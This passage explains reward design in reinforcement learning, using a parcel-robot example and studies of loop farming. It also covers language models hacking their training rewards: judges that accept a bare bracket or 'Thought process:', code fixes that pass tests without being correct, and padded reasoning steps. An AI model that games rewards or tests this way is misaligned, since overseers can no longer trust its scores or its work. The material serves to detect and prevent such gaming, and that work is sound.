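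Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, training a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They compared a baseline reward with two versions that added hints about staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. One version rewarded these directly at every step, and the other used them as potentials. They scored all three on the baseline reward alone, so the hints could not inflate the results.

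Over ten runs each, the potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return. It was more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct hints and 2.025 for the baseline. With the baseline reward alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, which probably kept it from falling early in training, but it often fell in fast turns later. Both kinds of hint corrected this.

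The two methods differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based version's performance changed little. When direct hints were weighted heavily, the robot followed them at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body has to lean and sway. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version held the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the hinted height, while the potential-based version averaged 0.639 metres.

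Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because it made training unstable, and they acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. The effect is small here. Leaving out γ = 0.99 is equivalent to adding 1 percent of each hint directly to the reward. Even at ten times the tuned weight, the upright hint adds at most 0.1 per step this way, while matching the commanded speed adds up to 10.

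Gupta and colleagues report much worse results, including large performance losses with potential-based shaping. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, they gave a bonus for actions that matched a known good policy. Adding the bonus directly gave a score of 499, but converting it to potential-based form gave 9. When the bonus was for copying a bad policy instead, the direct form scored 9 and the potential-based form scored 500.

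Gupta and colleagues note that these hints depended on the agent's actions, which the 1999 theorem doesn't allow. The same cancellation explains the reversal. If the potential depends on both the state and the action, the shaping rewards from that step on add up to minus the potential of the action just taken. An action that matches the good policy is therefore penalized by exactly the amount meant to encourage it. The results are a good reason not to put action hints into the formula, but they don't show that potentials that depend only on the state impair learning.

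Another of their tests used a hint for high speed in Mountain Car. The potential-based version scored 0.00 and the direct bonus scored 0.63. The comparison includes no agent trained on the task reward alone, so it can't show whether the potential-based shaping harmed the agent or just failed to help. Their theorem would predict that it fails to help an agent that never reaches the goal.

### Fading the shaping reward out

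A designer can use an imperfect bonus early in training, then reduce its weight to zero so that the final stretch uses the task reward alone.

The total reward for one lap determines when a fading bonus stops making a loop worthwhile. In the bicycle example without discounting, the original bonus of 3 per step right made each lap worth 1 point. At weight $w$, a lap is worth $3w - 2$, which is negative once $w$ falls below two thirds. If the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 900,000 steps, circling yields a positive total for the first 300,000. The agent then has 600,000 steps to unlearn it, but after so much circling it has seldom seen the goal and may have stopped exploring.

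A schedule that runs too fast removes the guidance before the agent has found the goal. The schedule can instead depend on the agent's success rate, but it then also needs a deadline, because an agent that farms from the start never succeeds often enough to trigger the fade. Bahrpeyma includes scheduled shaping among twelve families of changing rewards and says it is unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

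### Learning how much weight to give a hint

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the training process set the weight. The agent learns from

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $f$ the designer's hint and $z$ a learned weight that can differ between situations. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy on the combined reward, and then the algorithm estimates how the weights influenced that policy and shifts them in the direction that raises the task return.

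In a pole-balancing task with episodes of up to 200 steps, the standard algorithm PPO levelled off at about 170 steps in the version with discrete actions. With a helpful hint, all the shaping methods came close to 200. Hu and colleagues then reversed the hint to penalise the agent for straightening the pole. Agents that added this reversed hint to the task reward with no learned weight did badly throughout. Two of the three learned-weight methods learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a reward, and recovered to around 180 steps or better.

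One weight for the whole task worked better and faster than separate weights whenever the hint was entirely good or entirely bad, but it did worse when the hint was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

BARFI, a method from Gupta and colleagues, works on a similar principle. They tested it in a small grid where the agent earned 50 each time it entered the centre and 100 at the goal, so it could gain more by cycling through the centre. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre, and its agents avoided the cycle. On CartPole, it scored 487 with the good hint and 476 with the bad one. The 487 is slightly below the 499 from adding the good hint directly, but BARFI also protects against the bad hint.

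Both methods need some variation in the task return. If every run fails and earns zero, no change to the weights appears to improve the return, so the algorithm gets no signal to reduce a bonus that the agent is farming. A learned weight can therefore help an agent that succeeds occasionally, but probably not one that never leaves the loop.

### Letting the order of failures change

A designer can also let the shaping reward change how failures rank against each other, as long as every success still earns more than any failure. The Tev environments for language-model agents do this. For example, a success could earn exactly 1 and a failure could earn partial credit between 0 and $b$, where $b$ is less than 1. If the code computes the credit once, from the final state of the run, the agent gains nothing by repeating an intermediate step.

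A reward that ranks runs correctly can still produce the wrong policy, because the agent maximizes its average reward. With $b = 0.5$, a safe half-solution earns 0.5 every time. An all-or-nothing attempt that succeeds 40 percent of the time earns 0.4 on average, so the agent chooses the half-solution and never completes the task.

The possible damage has a limit. Let $p^*$ be the highest success rate that any policy can reach, and $p$ the success rate of the policy that earns the most with partial credit. That policy earns at most $p + (1-p)b$, and it must earn at least $p^*$, so

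$$p \ge \frac{p^* - b}{1 - b}.$$

If the best possible success rate is 90 percent, a maximum credit of 0.1 keeps the agent's rate at 88.9 percent or higher, and a maximum of 0.5 keeps it at 80 percent or higher. If the best possible rate is 5 percent, even a maximum credit of 0.1 guarantees no minimum success rate.

### When each choice makes sense

The task reward alone is the safest choice when an untrained agent reaches the goal often enough to learn from it, as in the crystal-alignment task. A short trial run can show whether it does. If it doesn't, the designer can first train the agent on human demonstrations, as OpenAI did in Minecraft. This puts the designer's knowledge into the starting policy and also suits policy-gradient learners, which potential-based shaping may not help.

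A potential makes sense when the learner estimates values and the designer can roughly measure progress from the state. It is also the better way to give a hint when nobody knows how heavily to weight it, because training the humanoid robot worked across a hundredfold range of weights. A potential is more likely to make training steadier than much faster.

A reward that changes the objective is easiest to justify when the agent has a lasting limit, such as a short planning horizon, and the designer can train many agents and compare them on the task itself. Any upgrade to the agent is a reason to repeat the comparison, because a more capable agent may find a loop that the old one missed. If the agent only lacks experience, fading out the bonus is a better fit. Learning how much weight to give a hint is useful when the designer doubts the hint and the agent already succeeds occasionally. Partial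 credit for failures works when the most a failure can earn is well below the success rate the agent can eventually reach, so on the hardest tasks it works only if the credit is tiny.

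## Checking a reward before training

A reviewer can find many loops with pencil and paper before training starts. Take a warehouse robot that has 200 steps to deliver a parcel. It earns 1 each time it picks the parcel up and 10 for delivering it, which ends the episode, and it loses 0.1 for every step. The robot starts beside the parcel and needs 20 steps to pick it up and deliver it, so a direct delivery earns 1 + 10 − 2 = 9. The robot can earn nine times as much by stalling, even though a delivery earns ten times as much as a pick-up. A reviewer will find this by working through six questions in order.

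### What is the task reward, apart from any shaping?

The robot's owner wants the parcel delivered, preferably soon. The task reward is therefore 10 for a delivery and −0.1 for each step. The pick-up bonus is a shaping reward because its only purpose is to help the robot learn, so the designer has to explain why it is safe.

This separation is the first of eight sanity checks for rewards that Knox and colleagues published in 2021. A reward that includes shaping fails the check unless its designer followed a method known to be safe or argued persuasively that the shaping does no harm. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 driving papers that used shaping. None of the eight described its shaping separately from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two, about a racing game, rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the track and noted that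 this kept them off the best racing line.

Two more checks are whether the reward leaves out an outcome that matters and whether it counts any outcome twice. The agent has no incentive to seek or avoid an outcome that is missing. The robot's reward has no term for damage, for example, so the robot loses no reward by throwing the parcel the last few metres. An outcome that is counted twice gets too much weight. A driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, and a second bonus for closing the gripper on the parcel would more than double the reward the robot gets from picking it up repeatedly. Knox and colleagues treat both problems as warnings that call for a closer look.

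An outcome on the list can also be measured in the wrong way. If a driving reward measures the fraction of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second car.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests deciding what belongs in the task reward by repeatedly asking why each objective matters. A driver who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks ultimately wants a short trip. The robot should pick up the parcel only because it can't deliver it otherwise, so the task reward should not include the pick-up.

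Their next step needs care because the algorithm can replace an outcome with its causes to make measurement easier. A pick-up is a cause of a delivery, so if the designer's diagram shows pick-ups as the only cause and they are easier to measure, the algorithm will drop deliveries and keep pick-ups.

Shi and Knox then set the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of invented runs. Suppose the person prefers a run with one pick-up and a delivery to a run with 100 pick-ups and no delivery. The delivery must then be worth more than 99 pick-ups, which rules out a bonus of 1 per pick-up with a delivery reward of 10. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights. Shi and Knox develop the process and its theory but do not test how consistently people answer such questions.

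### Which rewarded events can recur, and what resets them?

Delivery ends the episode, so the robot can earn that reward only once. It can earn the pick-up bonus again whenever the parcel has left its gripper. The obvious way to release the parcel is to put it down, but other ways may also work, depending on what the code checks.

Suppose the code gives the bonus whenever the gripper sensor detects a parcel that it didn't detect one step earlier. The bonus then also resets when a parcel slips out or when a loose grip makes the sensor flicker. A reviewer should therefore list the resets from the code and the environment rather than from the designer's description of the task, including resets that the agent doesn't cause, such as a worker putting fallen parcels back on the shelf.

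### What does the smallest loop earn per step?

Picking the parcel up and putting it down takes two steps and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 0.4 per step. Repeating this for the whole episode earns 100 − 20 = 80. The robot can earn slightly more, 81, by looping for 180 steps, which earns 72, and then delivering the parcel, which earns another 9. A robot that does this completes every delivery, so its success rate is perfect.

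Discounting doesn't help much here. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, looping forever is worth about 40, compared with about 7.4 for a direct delivery.

The reward per step also shows how large a fix must be. The loop stops earning anything if the designer cuts the pick-up bonus to 0.2 or raises the step cost to 0.5. Raising the step cost would also lower a direct delivery's return to 1, so cutting the bonus is the better choice.

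Reviewers should check slower loops too, because repairing only the fastest one leaves the others in place. Suppose the robot can shake the parcel loose in three steps and pick it up again in one. The robot earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 per loop, or 0.15 per step. Over 200 steps that comes to 30, more than three times the return from a direct delivery.

### What does undoing the act cost?

The robot currently gets no penalty for putting the parcel down. If the designer adds a penalty of 1, each two-step loop gives a net reward of −0.2, the same as standing still for two steps. Looping for 180 steps and then delivering the parcel then gives a total reward of −9.

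The penalty should apply whenever the parcel leaves the gripper, except at the delivery point. If the code penalizes only the "put down" command, the robot can still shake the parcel loose without a penalty. Penalizing the delivery too would reduce the return from a direct delivery to 8, which does no harm in this case because every successful run would lose the same 1 point.

### What happens when the episode ends?

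The reviewer lists every way an episode can end and works out the return for each. If time runs out while the robot is holding the parcel, the robot keeps the point for the last pick-up. Picking up the parcel once and waiting therefore earns −19, compared with −20 for doing nothing, a difference too small to matter.

Falling down a staircase is a bigger problem, because the step penalty can make it better to fail quickly, as with the lava pit. If a fall after five steps ends the episode, the robot loses only 0.5, while a failed delivery attempt loses 20. Attempting the delivery is better than falling only if the robot succeeds more than 67 percent of the time. Under the original reward, even a clumsy robot had a reason to avoid the stairs, because it could earn 80 by looping. Repairing the loop removed that reason, so the reviewer has to recheck the ways an episode can end after each repair.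 Applying the step penalty to the unused steps after a fall would remove the advantage of falling early.

These calculations require the full specification: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described all four thoroughly, and they got the missing details by writing to the researchers. The length of a time step is easy to overlook. If an engineer halves it, the robot gets 400 steps in the same episode. If pick-ups and put-downs still take one step each, looping under the original reward earns 160, while a direct delivery takes 40 steps and earns 7.

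### Does a looping run score below idling and below success?

The last question tests the whole reward at once. The reviewer writes down a few runs, decides which are better, and checks whether the returns agree:

| Run | Original reward | Putting down costs 1 | Any loss of the parcel costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Pick up and put down for 180 steps, then deliver | 81 | −9 | −9 |
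| Pick up and put down throughout | 80 | −20 | −20 |
| Pick up and shake loose for 180 steps, then deliver | 36 | 36 | −9 |
| Do nothing | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Direct delivery scores highest only under the last version of the reward. Looping for the whole episode still ties with doing nothing, which is acceptable because both earn 29 points less than a delivery. A larger penalty would break the tie, but it would also make a robot that is still learning to grip lose more points for every accidental drop.

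Knox and colleagues state the general test for a pair of runs A and B as

$$A \prec B \iff G(A) < G(B),$$

where $A \prec B$ means that people consider A worse and $G$ is the return. One pair that violates this is enough to show a flaw. It works best with pairs that nobody would argue about. For driving, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

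A driving reward from 2018 shows how this happens. At each step of a tenth of a second, the car earned a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, and it lost 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 20 kilometres per hour, it earns enough in half a second to cover the penalty. The penalty looks large next to the reward for one step, just as the robot's delivery reward looks large next to the reward for one pick-up.

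With more than a few runs, a reviewer may want a single score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking with the ranking by return:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the return and the person's ranking put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

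Suppose the owner ranks the robot's runs, excluding the shaking one, with direct delivery first, delayed delivery second, and looping throughout tied with doing nothing for last. The original reward orders three pairs as the owner does, reverses two, and separates the tied pair. Its score is 1/√30, or about 0.18. Adding a penalty for putting the parcel down raises the score to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between rewards for a small simulated world. They chose rewards that trained good agents 41 percent more often when they could see the score. The score is less suitable for approving a reward, because it averages over all pairs of runs. Suppose a reward ranks 100 ordinary runs correctly but puts one looping run above all of them, when it should be last. The score is still 0.96, although an agent that maximises the return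 will loop. A reviewer should therefore check the highest-scoring run as well as the score, and make sure the runs include a loop. The robot's repaired reward got a perfect score only because the comparison left out the shaking run.

Two of the eight checks by Knox and colleagues apply only after someone has trained an agent. One covers loopholes that agents have learned, and the other covers adjusting a reward by trial and error.

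### How much risk does the reward make worthwhile?

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still make reckless driving worthwhile. To test for this, Knox and colleagues compare a safe run with a gamble. Let B be the safe run, C the gamble's good outcome and A its bad outcome. At some probability $p$ of success, the gamble has the same average return as the safe run:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}.$$

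This value of $p$ is the *indifference point*. An agent with a higher chance of success earns more on average by taking the gamble. The reviewer compares the indifference point with the risk people would accept.

In their worked example, a crash earns −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10, so $p$ = 5/20 = 0.25. Driving earns more on average than staying parked if the car completes more than one trip in four. At exactly one in four, the car crashes three times for every successful trip. If a trip is 1 kilometre and each crash happens halfway, it drives 0.83 kilometres per crash.

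Two of the nine driving rewards ranked a crash below staying parked. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second, so waiting out a 20-second limit scores −1. The indifference point, where crossing and waiting have the same expected score, is a success rate of 9/11, or about 82 percent, if we ignore the small time penalty during the crossing. A car that crashed at one crossing in six would therefore still score higher on average than a car that waited.

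Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine came from the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

The main objection is that a heavy penalty for collisions can teach a car that drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The smaller penalty should only be temporary shaping, and the final reward should still reflect the risk that people accept.

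The same calculation works for the robot. Suppose a ramp cuts the trip from 20 steps to 10, but the parcel sometimes falls off at the last step and breaks, which ends the episode. With a penalty of 1 for losing the parcel, the ramp earns 10 if the parcel survives and −1 if it breaks, while the safe route earns 9. The indifference point is a 10/11 chance of the parcel surviving, so under this reward the robot should take the ramp if fewer than one parcel in eleven breaks. If the owner would accept at most one broken parcel in a thousand, the reward for a run with a broken parcel has to be about −990.

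### Letting a program look for the loop

A program can find loops that a person would overlook. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the environment and the reward separately before training. Its sample test takes up to 100 steps and checks, among other things, that the reward is a number of the right type. The robot's original reward would pass that test, but a designer can add a more useful one by scripting the runs in the table, playing them in the real environment, and rejecting any version of the reward that gives a looping script more than a direct delivery. Reviewers of reward models for mathematics can do the same with solutions that repeat a step.

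**Testing a progress bonus.** Some bonuses $F(\varphi,\psi)$ depend only on the progress scores before and after a step, $\varphi$ and $\psi$. *ViStep-RL* (2026) calls such a bonus *loop-neutral* if it adds up to zero over every sequence of scores that ends where it began. The paper proves that $F$ is loop-neutral exactly when $F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$ for some function $h$.

If $F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$ for some function $h$, the differences cancel around any loop. Conversely, suppose every loop earns nothing, and let $h(x) = F(0,x)$. Staying at 0 earns nothing, so $F(0,0) = 0$. Going from 0 to $x$ and back earns nothing, so $F(x,0) = -h(x)$. Going from 0 to $\varphi$, on to $\psi$ and back to 0 gives $h(\varphi) + F(\varphi,\psi) - h(\psi) = 0$, so $F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$.

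A program can check that the bonus adds up to zero around every loop by testing only loops of up to three steps, because the proof uses no others. With 11 progress levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the 121 loops that go from 0 through two levels and back cover every possible loop. A bonus equal to the current score fails because staying at any level above zero earns reward. For example, holding a score of 0.8 for 20 steps earns 16, while rising steadily to 1 over the same 20 steps earns 10.5. The test ignores discounting, and it also rejects bonuses whose loops lose reward, even though an agent has no reason to farm them.

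**Searching a graph.** For rewards that depend on more than a progress score, a program can draw every state as a point and every possible move as an arrow labelled with its reward. In 1978 the computer scientist Richard Karp published a method for finding the highest average reward per step around any cycle. In a graph with $n$ states, let $D_k(v)$ be the highest total reward of any path of exactly $k$ moves from the start to state $v$. The best average among the cycles that the agent can reach is

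$$\max_v \; \min_{0 \le k < n} \; \frac{D_n(v) - D_k(v)}{n-k},$$

leaving out any state or path length for which no such path exists. The method works because a path of $n$ moves among $n$ states has to visit some state twice, and so contains a cycle.

At the shelf, the robot is either empty-handed or holding the parcel. Under the original reward, picking up the parcel earns 0.9 after the step penalty, and putting it down or waiting earns −0.1. After one move, the best total reward is −0.1 if the robot ends empty-handed and 0.9 if it ends holding the parcel. After two moves, the best total is 0.8 in either state. For the empty-handed state, the formula gives the smaller of (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 and (0.8 + 0.1)/1 = 0.9, which is 0.4. For the holding state, it gives (0.8 − 0.9)/1 = −0.1. The larger of these two results, 0.4, is the average reward per step for repeatedly picking up the parcel and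 putting it down. Adding a penalty of 1 for putting the parcel down lowers the best average to −0.1, so no cycle between these two states has a positive total reward.

**Solving a small model exactly.** The graph search assumes that the agent can choose every arrow. If some moves depend on luck, a cycle may include an outcome that the agent can't bring about reliably. A program can then work backwards from the time limit instead. Let $V_k(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, and let $V_0(s) = 0$. Then

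$$V_k(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[r + V_{k-1}(s')\big],$$

with no further return once an episode has ended. For the robot's original reward, this gives 81 and the plan that earns it. The designer expected 9, and any higher figure means that the robot has something better to do than deliver the parcel directly. With a charge only for putting the parcel down, the program returns 36 if the model includes shaking, and 9 if the modeller left shaking out.

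Larger tasks have too many states to list. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes a planning program that compares each new state with earlier ones on the same path and adds up the rewards in between. Because exact repeats are rare in large tasks, it also checks for states that are nearly the same. In the paper, this check keeps the planner from wasting effort on loops. The paper describes most loops that gain or lose reward as quirks of the test environment, but a reviewer needs to find the ones that gain reward. The comparison has to ignore details that never repeat, such as the clock. It also has to include any record of rewards already collected, or it will report loops that the agent can't repeat for reward.

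**Searching for high-reward behaviour.** A program can also search for the runs that earn the most reward, which doesn't require defining a loop in advance. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this for reward models learned from people. The method first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then generates runs with a high predicted reward, a person labels them, and the reward model is retrained on the labels. The search also includes a term that favours realistic runs. A weak term lets the search produce impossible behaviour, while one that is too strong keeps it from finding anything unusual.

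In a navigation task with simulated users, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75 percent of the time. But the users labelled each step separately as good, neutral or unsafe. A pick-up looks good every time, so these labels probably wouldn't expose the robot's loop. A reviewer who uses this kind of search to look for farming should show people whole runs.

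Bahrpeyma recommends testing rewards that change for profitable cycles and for reward that leaks through final states. When a language model writes the reward code, he suggests running automated structural checks and searching for counterexamples before anyone uses the code. None of the works cited here measures what share of farmable loops any of these checks catches before training.

### Predicting which loophole training will find

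In 2026, researchers evaluated checks made before training for other kinds of reward hacking, mostly in language models learning to write code or solve mathematics problems. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined programming tasks in which a model earns its reward by passing tests. In one existing training dataset, 19.4 percent of 873 runs passed their tests with a fix that behaved differently from the correct one on a case described in the task.

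In the same audit, language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, and 61.9 percent of those tests rejected the known correct fix. A repair to a reward can likewise penalise a direct delivery, so the reviewer should score one again after each change.

A list of flaws doesn't tell a reviewer which one an agent will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a language model that earns its reward when another model, the judge, accepts its answer to a mathematics problem. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates, and call the result *exposure*:

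$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{rate of production} \times \text{rate of acceptance},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step. In their runs $N$ was 256. A trick that the model produces 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time would earn about 6 rewards per step. A trick with rates of 1 and 90 percent would earn about 2, so the model should learn the first one sooner, although the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

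Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against seven judges in 36 main runs, and the model exploited a trick in 12 of them. In all 12, the trick it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that trick in six runs, and the model's production rate alone identified it in two. They also recorded predictions before ten further runs and named the correct trick in nine.

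All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. On a hard problem, the trick is often the only answer in its GRPO group that receives any reward, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on training as it did on easy problems.

The experiments used 14 known tricks. The model almost never produced them by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training data. One trick repeats a phrase five times, but this isn't farming because the judge rewards the answer only once.

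The same reasoning should apply to loops, though these experiments don't test it. An untrained robot that chooses among five actions at random has a 1 in 25 chance of picking the parcel up and putting it down in its first two steps. Its chance of following one particular 20-step route to the delivery point is about 1 in 95 trillion. The robot will collect the loop's reward thousands of times before its first delivery, so a reviewer should check short loops near the starting point first.

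Fixing only the most exposed loophole may delay reward hacking only briefly. In two of the ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that the model had exploited first in an earlier run. The model exploited another trick instead, and started only 10 and 20 steps later, in runs of 300 steps. Similarly, if the robot's designer penalized putting the parcel down but not shaking it loose, the robot would soon switch to shaking it loose.

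In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. For each programming problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. It draws a batch of simulated attempts, updates the probabilities as training would, and repeats. They estimate the size of those updates from real training runs on a smaller model.

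Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would start in a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans. The median prediction was off by 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. How often a model hacked before training was, by itself, a poor predictor of when hacking would start. Hacking tended to start earlier when training began with easy problems and when the model made more attempts at each problem.

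They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, and real runs with the chosen orders went almost twice as long before hacking took over. This method is useful when a loophole is too hard to close. It requires a detector for the hack and several training runs in which the hack has already appeared, so it can't reveal a loop that nobody has noticed. If the reviewer already knows about the loop and can remove its reward, as with the robot's pick-ups, the reviewer gains little by predicting when an agent will find it.

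## Rewarding the reasoning steps of language models

A language model usually solves a math problem by writing out its reasoning before it gives an answer. During training, a program can compare the answer with the known solution and give a reward if they match. This *success reward* is sparse because the model can receive it only after the final answer. A *process reward model* adds intermediate rewards by scoring each step of the reasoning.

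### How a step earns its score

The training code splits a solution into steps, often at blank lines or at markers such as "Step 2". The process reward model, itself a trained language model, reads the question and everything up to the end of a step, and estimates how likely the step is to be correct, usually as a number from 0 to 1. It learns this from labelled examples. People can write the labels, but it is cheaper to have another language model continue the solution several times from each step, and to label the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer.

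Under that rule, a step that contributes nothing can also count as correct. If a model writes "Step done." in the middle of a sound solution, a continuation can still reach the answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores. Let $p_k$ be the score of step $k$, $K$ the number of steps, $S$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ the weight of the success reward. Without discounting, the return is

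$$G = c\,S + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_K.$$

Because no score is below zero, adding filler almost always increases the total reward. With $c = 5$, six filler steps that score 0.9 each earn 5.4, more than a correct answer. Fifty filler steps that score only 0.12 each earn 6. The model can gain reward from filler even when the process reward model correctly rates it as almost worthless.

### A solution with more than 140 steps

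Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used these same weights and found this kind of padding. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions from MathInstruct, a public collection. The model solved 24.90 percent of the competition problems in the MATH test set before training and 30.58 percent after training with the success reward alone. When they added step scores, accuracy fell to 11.16 percent after one pass through the training questions and kept falling with further training, so they reported the early figure.

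One solution shows what the model had learned. The problem is to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The solution begins with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and three similar headings, which contain no mathematics but score between 0.93 and 0.98. Together they earn 4.78, almost as much as the 5 added for a correct answer. The later steps shrink to a single word or an emoji and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution has a return of 146.42, and since no step can earn more than 1, it must have more than 140 steps.

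Gao and colleagues then tested several remedies on padded solutions they wrote themselves. They started with a solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and padded it in three ways: adding lines such as "Step done." at the end, repeating a middle step, and repeating the sentence that gives the answer. A reward fails the test if it gives the padded version a higher return than the original.

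Subtracting a constant penalty from each step's score failed on all three kinds of padding. A penalty large enough to stop the padding would also fall on every useful step. Dividing the total score by the number of steps failed when the solution repeated the answer sentence enough times. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.8, and repeating the last step five more times raises it to 0.86.

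### Clip and Delta

The two corrections that Gao and colleagues propose put an upper limit on what all the steps of a solution can earn together. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.13 gets −0.77. A hundred steps that score 0.13 would add 13 to the return under plain summation, but with the threshold they subtract 77. Filler that scores above the threshold doesn't change the return.

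The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives another reward that is never positive, the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. A probability of 0.98 becomes a reward of −0.02, and 0.13 becomes −2.04. This reward slightly penalizes even excellent steps, whereas Clip gives them zero.

*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step earns nothing from the process reward model, because the success reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. The total is

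$$(p_1 - p_2) + (p_2 - p_3) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_1.$$

Every score except the first cancels, as potentials do along a path, so the total can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, the reverse of potential-based shaping, which subtracts the old value from the new one. Training evaluates each step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, and under Delta that sum is $p_k$ plus the success reward. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and none for the scores of later steps. Potential-based shaping would give a policy-gradient learner no such guidance on average.

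Delta alone still leaves the model a small reason to pad. The concluding step gets credit only for the success reward, while a filler step written in its place gets that credit plus its own score. Adding a hundred filler steps gains no more than adding one, but adding one is still slightly better than concluding immediately. Applying Clip first removes this advantage, because the filler's score is then at most zero.

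| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 |
| With step scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
| With step scores rescaled to a standard size, after two passes | 29.66 |
| The same, after five passes | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 |

The corrections clearly prevent the damage, but the evidence that the corrected scores help is much weaker. Gao and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the corrected scores to the success reward changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when each model gave its most likely answer, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the models sampled their answers at random.

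### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up the scores is itself the mistake. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they commonly rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin the rest. Cheng and colleagues train on the same quantity. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

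$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(p_t,\dots,p_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it, and steps after it get neither credit nor blame.

In practice, their code still adds up the scores, but first multiplies each by a weight,

$$\frac{e^{-p_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-p_j/T}},$$

which is close to 1 for the lowest score when $T$ is small. They used $T = 0.1$. Their process reward model gives wrong steps negative scores, so a solution might score 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4. The weighted total is −0.198. Five more steps at 0.5 raise it only to −0.195, whereas the plain sum would rise from 0.7 to 3.2.

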